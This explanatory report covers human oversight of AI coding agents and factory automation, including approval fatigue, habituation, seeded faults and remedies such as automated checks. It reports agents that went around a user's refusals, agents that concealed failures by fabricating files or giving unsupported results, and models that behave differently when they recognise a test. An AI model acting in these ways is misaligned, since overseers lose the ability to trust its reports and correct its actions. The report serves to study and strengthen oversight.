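A company that uses AI agents faces the same trade-off between careful checking and faster work, but it often leaves the choice to the agent's user, who can read every approval request, skim them or switch them off. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, and it may take dozens of steps to finish one task.

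### What the overseer of an agent does

An agent can show an approval prompt before an action, such as deleting a folder, or present a plan for the overseer to accept or reject before it starts a task. The overseer can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, or review the finished work by reading or testing it.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They rarely watched an agent in real time, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. When the agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review everything again in case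 it had changed something else. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

An approval prompt may not contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted without an approval prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, so even an attentive overseer might approve it, though the script could contain any instructions.

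### Anthropic's approval experiment

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The researchers also gave the same commands to an AI classifier that can block an agent's actions.

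The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far their mistakes overlapped.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. A person who clicks through prompts is therefore a poor backup for an automated check, at least for commands like these.

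Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic didn't report how often they rejected harmless commands, so the cause of the fall is unclear. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers wrongly rejected harmless commands at that rate throughout, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, where zero means being unable to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. But lapses of attention could produce the same figures, as with the inspector whose mind wandered for a fifth of the shift.

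Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been clicking faster from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. The experiment measured decline within one session, as Mackworth's clock test did, so it can't show what happens over months.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have looked harder if their own files had been at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The result is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands while clicking through prompts, but the rate in everyday work could be quite different from 13.6%.

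People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who didn't work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The prompts described each action in plain language. The session was also short, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so people had little chance to get used to approving everything. Yan's experiment differs from Anthropic's in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

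Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in Yan's experiment. Another group set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who saw every prompt. Part of this gap may exist because people who had banned a whole category of actions were never asked about them individually, so those prompts went only to people who hadn't banned them.

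### Approving actions and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions. This alone doesn't show that they are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, an overseer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users reject 3%, far more than this overseer would, presumably because they want something done differently. But the rejection rate doesn't show whether they catch the dangerous commands.

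The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they are still willing to push back. A plan describes the task in terms the user cares about, and changing it takes little effort before the work has started. But 39% isn't a detection rate either, because users may reject a plan that contains no error if they prefer another approach.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. About 62% had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention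 to what they approve, much like operators with alarm fatigue. But some users may also switch off prompts deliberately because the files they work on are easy to restore.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. About 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This suggests the experiment's result also holds in real work. However, users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

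### Changes over months

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for fairly new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

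These figures could mean that oversight is eroding. When a user approves everything automatically, nobody checks an action before it happens, and even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In Anthropic's classification, 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may interrupt more turns because each turn contains more actions. If their turns contained twice as many actions as a new user's, a rate of 9% per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than the new user's 5%.

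Anthropic favours a more hopeful reading, in which experienced users oversee agents differently and perhaps better. New users can reject a bad action when the agent asks for approval, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users may know when the agent is likely to go wrong and watch more closely then, much as Moray and Inagaki's ideal operator would. Users also have to decide to interrupt, whereas they can click "approve" without reading anything. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

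Usage data don't show what share of the agent's errors users catch at each level of experience, which researchers would need to know to decide between these readings. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some users may just have been changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

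Code review provides better evidence about changes in the same people. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared software project, which someone usually reviews before it is added. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

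Approval of agents' code rose with each reviewer's experience more than with the calendar date, which makes better agents a less likely explanation. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the rise. Habituation is therefore a plausible explanation, but reviewers may also have learned which of an agent's changes were safe. Approval rates can't show whether more defects got through.

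Other studies of pull requests are more encouraging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects reviewed agents' changes less often than people's, but that the share of agents' changes going unreviewed fell steadily. Among projects that skipped some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that teams save their attention for riskier changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests received more comments than people's. Agents' pull requests received fewer comments later in the study, perhaps because agents had improved or reviewers had learned to judge their work faster. These findings are compatible with habituation, because a team can review more of an agent's changes while each reviewer looks at them less closely.

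### What people report and what they catch

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, because people may not notice themselves becoming less careful. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another described skipping review to meet a three-hour deadline.

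The same survey also supports the idea that people choose what to check closely. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 69% interrupted or redirected agents while they worked. However, after one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

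In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checks catch errors. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied tests. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. The table shows what happened in the 71 task attempts with usable results.

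| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Checked beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. Most failures came from checking the wrong thing. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't show this, but trying a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A company that only recorded whether people ran extra checks would have seen them in 92% of the tasks.

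Participants also judged their own success poorly. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which gives little support to the idea that people become better overseers just by using agents. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, although practice may also have helped.

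In other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful only briefly. This would contrast with Manzey's students, who kept checking carefully for the rest of the session after an early failure. But only six people had a correct task in between. And people fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session, so if the effect of the failure had simply worn off, they should have fixed about 39% again, not 9%.

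### How careless approvals could train an agent

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they may judge agents by whether users approve their work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could create a feedback loop. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training rewards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review harder.

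Suppose an agent has a flawed plan, and can either describe it openly or summarise it in a way that hides the flaw. A careful overseer investigates and approves the plan only 10% of the time in either case, so training on approvals favours neither description. A tired overseer approves the open description 50% of the time and the summary 90% of the time, so training favours the summary, even if nobody intends this. Other users of the same agent, including well-rested ones, could then also get summaries that hide flaws.

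Mitchell and colleagues argue for this loop but don't measure it in a deployed agent. Their argument also depends on developers using everyday approvals for training without checking them against better evidence. Developers increasingly use feedback from other AI systems instead, which might weaken the loop. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct an agent's mistakes.

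A simpler version of the problem could arise without retraining the model. Salerno and colleagues warn that some permission systems use people's past approvals to predict what they would allow. If users were approving out of fatigue or under a deadline, such a system would treat their careless approvals as preferences. The same could happen in a factory that retrains its inspection AI on inspectors' verdicts. If inspectors pass whatever the AI clears, defective parts that both missed would enter the training data as good ones.

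### How far the factory comparison holds

People who oversee agents share several problems with factory inspectors. Serious errors are probably rare among an agent's actions, so most checks find nothing. Overseers also get repeated approval prompts, most of which need no intervention. They may lose practice at coding too, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty". This is only one person's impression, but more skilled programmers were more likely to fix the hidden defects, so losing that skill would probably weaken oversight.

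Speed mostly makes an agent harder to oversee, because the agent can produce code faster than a person can read it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an early mistake can spread when an agent reuses a wrong result, causing several later errors. It also cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's, so a company can't tell from an agent's accuracy how many reviewers it needs.

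An agent can wait at an approval prompt while the overseer investigates, unlike an overheating chemical reactor, which keeps getting hotter. Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, although Claude itself made that classification. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take about eight irreversible ones.

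Agents' tasks are often open-ended, with no fixed standard of correctness. The Siemens workers could compare each circuit board with a photograph of a faultless one, but the overseer of an agent may have to work out what a correct result would look like. This makes errors harder to catch. It also makes any decline in oversight harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of the missed errors. The variety of agents' tasks may help, since people tend to watch better when a task is more varied. It probably helps more with reviewing plans than with reviewing approval prompts, which can be as repetitive as parts on a conveyor.

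Frequent model updates could help or harm oversight. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on knowing what the agent usually got wrong. A new model can make that knowledge outdated, while a factory machine may keep the same weaknesses for years. An update that causes obvious failures might prompt people to check more carefully for a while. One that removes the obvious errors but leaves the subtle ones would encourage people to check less. This second problem seems more likely as agents improve. Updates also make long studies harder to interpret, because a fall in corrections could come from a better model or a less careful overseer.

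Factory systems can also give misleading reports. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open. But a faulty valve indicator doesn't change its reading according to what the operator is likely to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources or fabricating files. They warn that an agent that can predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide its problems there. This would make oversight weaker than in a factory, especially for someone who reads only the agent's summary.

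Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so tests could make an agent look more reliable than it is in normal use. A company that relied on those tests would check the agent too rarely. In the earlier model of how often an operator should check a machine, an operator who thinks failures are four times rarer than they are will wait twice as long as they should between checks. That model also assumes that every check reveals any failure, which isn't true if an agent conceals some of its failures.

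## What keeps overseers effective

Plant managers need to know why oversight has weakened before they choose a remedy. A break can restore an inspector's attention, but it won't bring back a lost skill or make anyone suspicious of a machine that never seems to fail. Some remedies, such as cutting needless alarms and explaining an AI's verdicts, change what the machine shows people. Most of the remedies below change what people practise, how long they watch or how many decisions they have to make.

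### Training with an aid that fails

Trainers can counter complacency by letting people see the machine fail. Dietrich Manzey's research group in Berlin tested this with its simulated life-support system. In the group's first experiment, summarised by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), the diagnostic aid gave some trainees false diagnoses, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they didn't look at the readings more often while the aid reported no fault, so they could still have missed a fault it failed to report.

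Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses faults, with 24 engineering students. The students all learned to find faults by hand and then trained with the aid for an hour. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. The researchers warned both groups that it might fail. The students then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two of the 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

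When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had trained with a perfect aid missed it too, compared with 18% of the others. The groups were small (the percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. When the aid missed a second fault, the groups did about equally well. The first group had apparently learned from one failure after training what the others learned during it, but in a real plant that failure could be expensive.

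The training did not help students reject wrong diagnoses. About 74% of them followed the last one, with almost no difference between the groups. They seem to have judged the aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately. Muir and Moray, however, had found that distrust spreads between functions of one component, so a factory can't be sure whether its workers' distrust will spread. Staging both missed defects and false rejects in training would be safer.

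*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion, since failure training reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. In the 88-student experiment described earlier, two students still accepted a wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that in the same experiment, students' trust in the aid fell less after a second failure than after the first. Repeated demonstrations may therefore have less effect, although trust also had less room to fall the second time.

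This training needs only an hour or so and a way to stage failures. But the researchers tested students on the same day the students saw the failures, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts for months. The training could also make people too suspicious. Siemens workers who saw only a quality score erred mainly by overruling correct verdicts, and failure training might have made them do this more often.

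### Handing the task back

Another way to counter complacency is to return the automated task to the person temporarily. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants had to catch failures of an automated engine-monitoring routine. Everyone did this badly for the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard switched to manual monitoring.

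After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. The ten minutes may have reminded them what a normal engine looks like, or may simply have broken up the monotony.

A later experiment, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), found no such lasting benefit. Jones repeatedly gave the task back to the 54 participants for five minutes at a time. They detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they were in control, but the improvement ended when the automation took over again. Five minutes may have been too short, and with only nine people for each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

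Avril, Cegarra and colleagues compared 90 minutes of continuous automation with 90 minutes that included planned takeovers. When the automation was perfectly reliable and nobody took over, people looked at it less and less. With planned takeovers, this decline was much smaller. That is encouraging, but the result doesn't show whether takeovers help people catch failures, because perfectly reliable automation has none.

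Handing the task back probably helps for the rest of a session if the person has it for long enough. It is also one of the few remedies that could slow skill decay as well as complacency. However, the factory loses the automation for about 11% of the working time if the person takes over for ten minutes in every 90, and for 20% if they take over for five minutes after every 20. On a fast line, nobody could inspect every part by hand, so the factory would have to divert a sample. It should also choose a calm moment, because a handover during a disturbance could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

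The second group's version, in which only people who are poor at detecting failures take over, would require fewer takeovers. But a supervisor would need to know how many failures each person misses, and supervisors rarely know this unless the factory has planted some of the failures.

### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error that someone places in the work to test whether the overseer catches it. The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something like it for radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

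Seeding counters the low-prevalence effect by making faults less rare. If 2% of the boards had seeded faults, the inspector in the earlier example would see a defect about every four minutes instead of every two hours. Seeding may also reduce complacency, since the inspector can no longer assume there is nothing to find.

Airports have the longest experience with this. They use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* reports that the company has supported the UK's regulated scheme for over 20 years. The system typically adds a threat to 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

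Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. To test whether the screeners' scores were valid, they compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners with higher projection scores were more likely to find the real item, and the odds were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in score.

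Screeners still found real items less often than projected ones. Their average hit rate was 79% in covert tests, compared with about 90% for projections by the later part of the study. A screener who scores 90% on projections therefore wouldn't necessarily catch 90% of real threats.

The evidence that projections improve detection is weaker. Scores rose over the four years, but the screeners may have gained experience or come to recognise the pictures, and the study had no comparison group that worked without projections. Laboratory work gives the idea some support. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people watching simulated surveillance video missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and missed fewer when threats appeared more often.

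Unrealistic seeded faults could teach people to spot the wrong thing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% unrealistic in some way. For example, some threats seemed to cut through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. Someone who learns to spot such oddities will score well without getting better at finding bombs. A factory would have the same problem if all its seeded scratches came from one tool.

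Feedback can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no projection may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. This is one reason they don't think projections can replace covert tests.

Some airports use the scores to reward or penalise screeners, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low. These uses are risky when a score is based on few projections. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per person were enough for a rough comparison when the average hit rate was below 90%, but that decisions with consequences for one person needed roughly 160 to 320. More were needed as scores rose, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from average ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

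In a factory, the safest seeded faults are probably digital. An inspector who works from photographs can see a stored image of a faulty board without anyone putting a faulty board on the line. If a factory uses physical seeds, it needs a reliable way to remove them afterwards, or the test could send a bad part to a customer. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoided this problem because its dangerous commands existed only as text.

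### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Inspectors who see a verdict first may look for reasons to agree with it. A plant can counter this automation bias by having them record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others with 199 people who made decisions about food with a simulated AI. The other designs made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. As a group, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

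Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer can also make them ignore good advice. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. At Siemens, the AI alone did better than workers who saw only its score, so making those workers more independent might have let more defects through.

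It also takes time, because people have to do the full inspection themselves on every part. A factory could save time by asking for a first judgement on only, say, one part in 20. The factory would also have an ongoing record of how well its inspectors do without the AI, which could reveal skill decay long before the AI breaks down.

It's less obvious how to do this with an AI agent, because the overseer can't easily write the agent's plan or code in advance. But the overseer can usually write down a condition that a correct result must meet. In the billing task described earlier, for example, a programmer could have written the refund test before seeing any code.

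### Job rotation

Rotation counters the vigilance decrement. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, reports a study in which airport screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline then steepened. EU rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The limit is a sensible precaution, but 20 minutes has no special scientific basis.

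At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated between four positions, usually about every 20 minutes. This works because each bag is a separate problem, so a screener taking over doesn't need to know about earlier bags. But the manual control-room operators Bainbridge described needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, so operators who rotated every 20 minutes would spend much of their time catching up. Control rooms like these would probably do better with short breaks and a second person who also follows the process.

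Rotation also gives each person less practice, a drawback that is easier to miss. If four people share an inspection station equally, each gets a quarter of the practice. Rotation does little about complacency either, since the next person may trust the machine just as much. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between versions of the same task with and without AI. This could provide both variety and practice, but they don't report a trial. The evidence on rotation comes from airports and laboratories, not factories.

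### Required practice

In some industries, regulators require operators to stay in practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who keep their active status only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Every year, all licence holders also take an operating test and practise certain abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary.

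Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about 11% of a full-time quarter. Meeting this requirement shows that an operator has recently been at the controls, but if the reactor ran smoothly, they may not have diagnosed a single fault. The annual test and the practice with abnormal events partly make up for this, although operators may get good at the events they rehearse and stay poor at others.

The US rule for airline pilots is narrower. To fly passengers, they must have made at least three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. The rule doesn't measure how well they land or how much they fly by hand in between. It also doesn't cover the navigation and diagnosis that the 16 Boeing 747 pilots struggled with, although those pilots presumably met the rule.

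In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual flying skills. Three years later, the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots kept those skills. The agency was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually, so nobody could tell whether its encouragement had worked.

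A better rule for a factory would require both regular practice and a minimum score. For example, each inspector might have to check 200 parts a month without AI and find at least 80% of the defects planted among them. The right numbers would depend on how much harm a missed defect could do and how long an outage might last. Some of the practice could take place in simulation, without interrupting production. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did, but they caution that designed exercises may not cover the full range of cases in routine work.

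### Redesigning the oversight of agents

Training and rotation prepare people to make decisions but don't reduce how many they face, and people who oversee AI agents often face too many small ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers let agents carry out some actions within fixed limits, automate checks that need no human judgement, and group related actions for people to review together. An agent would still have to stop before an action with serious consequences, and might offer several options instead of one plan to accept or reject.

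Reviewing actions in batches could save overseers a lot of time. The agent in the earlier example takes 1,000 actions a day, about eight of them irreversible. If the overseer approves those eight individually and reviews the rest in 20 batches, careful review means 28 decisions. At three minutes each, they would take less than an hour and a half, compared with 50 hours for 1,000 separate approvals. This only works if the system correctly identifies the irreversible actions. Batching also delays the discovery of an early mistake, which may by then have affected everything after it. People are also likely to skim a batch that is too long.

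Other proposals try to make overseers think harder. At important moments, the system could ask the overseer what assumption their approval depends on. A company could also separate overseers from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, and stop rewarding overseers for speed. Separation would be hard for most users of coding agents, because they want the task finished and are also the only people checking it.

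Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that an overseer has stopped paying attention, such as review times that don't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. An overseer who knows that managers track review time can open a request, wait a few minutes and approve it without reading it.

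Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of these proposals. The table shows which remedies have some evidence from agents and which come from other kinds of work.

| Remedy | What it counters | Evidence from AI agents | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks on routine actions | Approval fatigue | Tested: Anthropic's check blocked 89% of dangerous commands | – |
| Rules set in advance | Too many prompts | Tested: in Yan's experiment, fewer prompts didn't make people more careful | – |
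| Review of plans or batches | Too many small decisions | Usage data only: users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions | – |
| Seeing the AI fail | Complacency | Mixed: any benefit seemed brief in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment | Simulated process control |
| Seeded faults | Complacency and rare errors | Used to measure overseers, not to improve them | Airport screening |
| Judging first | Automation bias | None | Decision aids |
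| Rotation and breaks | Vigilance decrement | None | Laboratories and airports |
| Practice without AI | Skill decay | None | Aviation and nuclear power |

Automated checks have the best evidence and depend least on people. For remedies meant to keep the overseer alert, developers mostly rely on experiments with older machines. These experiments are a reasonable guide to how attention and memory work, but not to how much a remedy would help someone review long, unfamiliar code.

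Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that overseers will simply adapt to agents, as users learned when to trust search engines. They argue that people can judge a search engine's results but have to follow an agent's actions as they happen. Dissanayake and colleagues' result on experience with agents also counts against relying on adaptation.

### Who checks the automated check

If an automated check takes over routine approvals, someone still has to notice when the check fails. Because a reliable check seldom needs correction, that person too could become complacent and lose skill, much as Gan and Gan's model would predict. A shared check could also let the same kind of error through for every user, whereas individual overseers might make different mistakes.

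The objection is partly right, but monitoring a whole system is easier in some ways than checking each output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs in real time from people who monitor a system's overall behaviour and can redesign or retrain it. The second group can work from days or weeks of records, so they don't have to stay alert for dangers that might appear within seconds.

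A team can test an automated check much more thoroughly than anyone could test a person. It could run 500 known dangerous commands through the check every week. If the share blocked fell from 89% to 80%, the check would miss 100 commands instead of 55, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A human overseer who saw 500 dangerous commands would soon realise it was a test, and would be tired by the end.

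But a fixed set of commands can't reveal a new kind of danger. Someone has to study real incidents, invent new tests and decide whether a strange result matters, which takes the same skill that routine automation tends to erode. With an automated check, people still have this work to do, but they can do it more slowly and in smaller amounts. The check solves much of the attention problem, but a company still has to keep a few people who understand the task well enough to find what it misses.

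### What EU law asks of factories

According to Gan and Gan's summary of the EU's AI Act, Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and that the systems' design helps them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, a company can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

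These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

Much factory AI may never come under either article. As passed in 2024, the Act treats AI in a machine as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and EU law requires an outside body to assess the machine. A learning system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near could qualify. One that inspects solder points usually wouldn't, because it protects product quality rather than the people around the machine.

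The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers the safety of the machine itself. It requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. People must also be able to correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe. The amendment to the AI Act also aimed to reduce overlap with product safety law, so manufacturers may meet many of their duties for AI in machines through the Machinery Regulation.

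The AI Act's list of high-risk systems also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. A factory could therefore face stricter duties for AI that tracks its inspectors' attention than for the AI whose output they check.

Where Article 26 does apply, Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't say how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without the AI if it were unavailable. The duty to have competent overseers arguably lasts as long as the system is in use, so a company whose overseers had lost the necessary skill could be breaking the law. But with no minimum amount of practice and no regular test, the company and the regulator might not find out. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes that oversight rules should require people to show that they can override the system,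 and that employers should provide regular practice without AI. The US rules for reactor operators already combine practice with an annual test.

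## How to measure oversight over a long factory deployment

A sensible rule on minimum practice depends on how quickly overseers get worse, and there is very little evidence about that. Each Siemens worker used the AI for at most 35 minutes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Langer and Baum, 2026) followed people for three months in their real jobs, but it covered only eight tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant and was mainly about what the work was like for them. A factory could follow more than a hundred people for a year and know which errors they missed.

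### Why a factory suits this kind of study

Inspectors do the same task thousands of times, so researchers can compare their tenth month with their first. Whether a circuit board has all its components is a factual question, and an electrical test can often answer it. The same people work at the same station on regular shifts, and the station can log every AI verdict and every human decision. If an inspector misses a fault, the plant can still stop the part before it ships.

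Researchers can't measure oversight from logs alone, so they also need faults that they know about in advance. People told Dissanayake and colleagues that they could stay active in an exchange with an AI without thinking about the content, and no single behaviour reliably indicated good or poor oversight.

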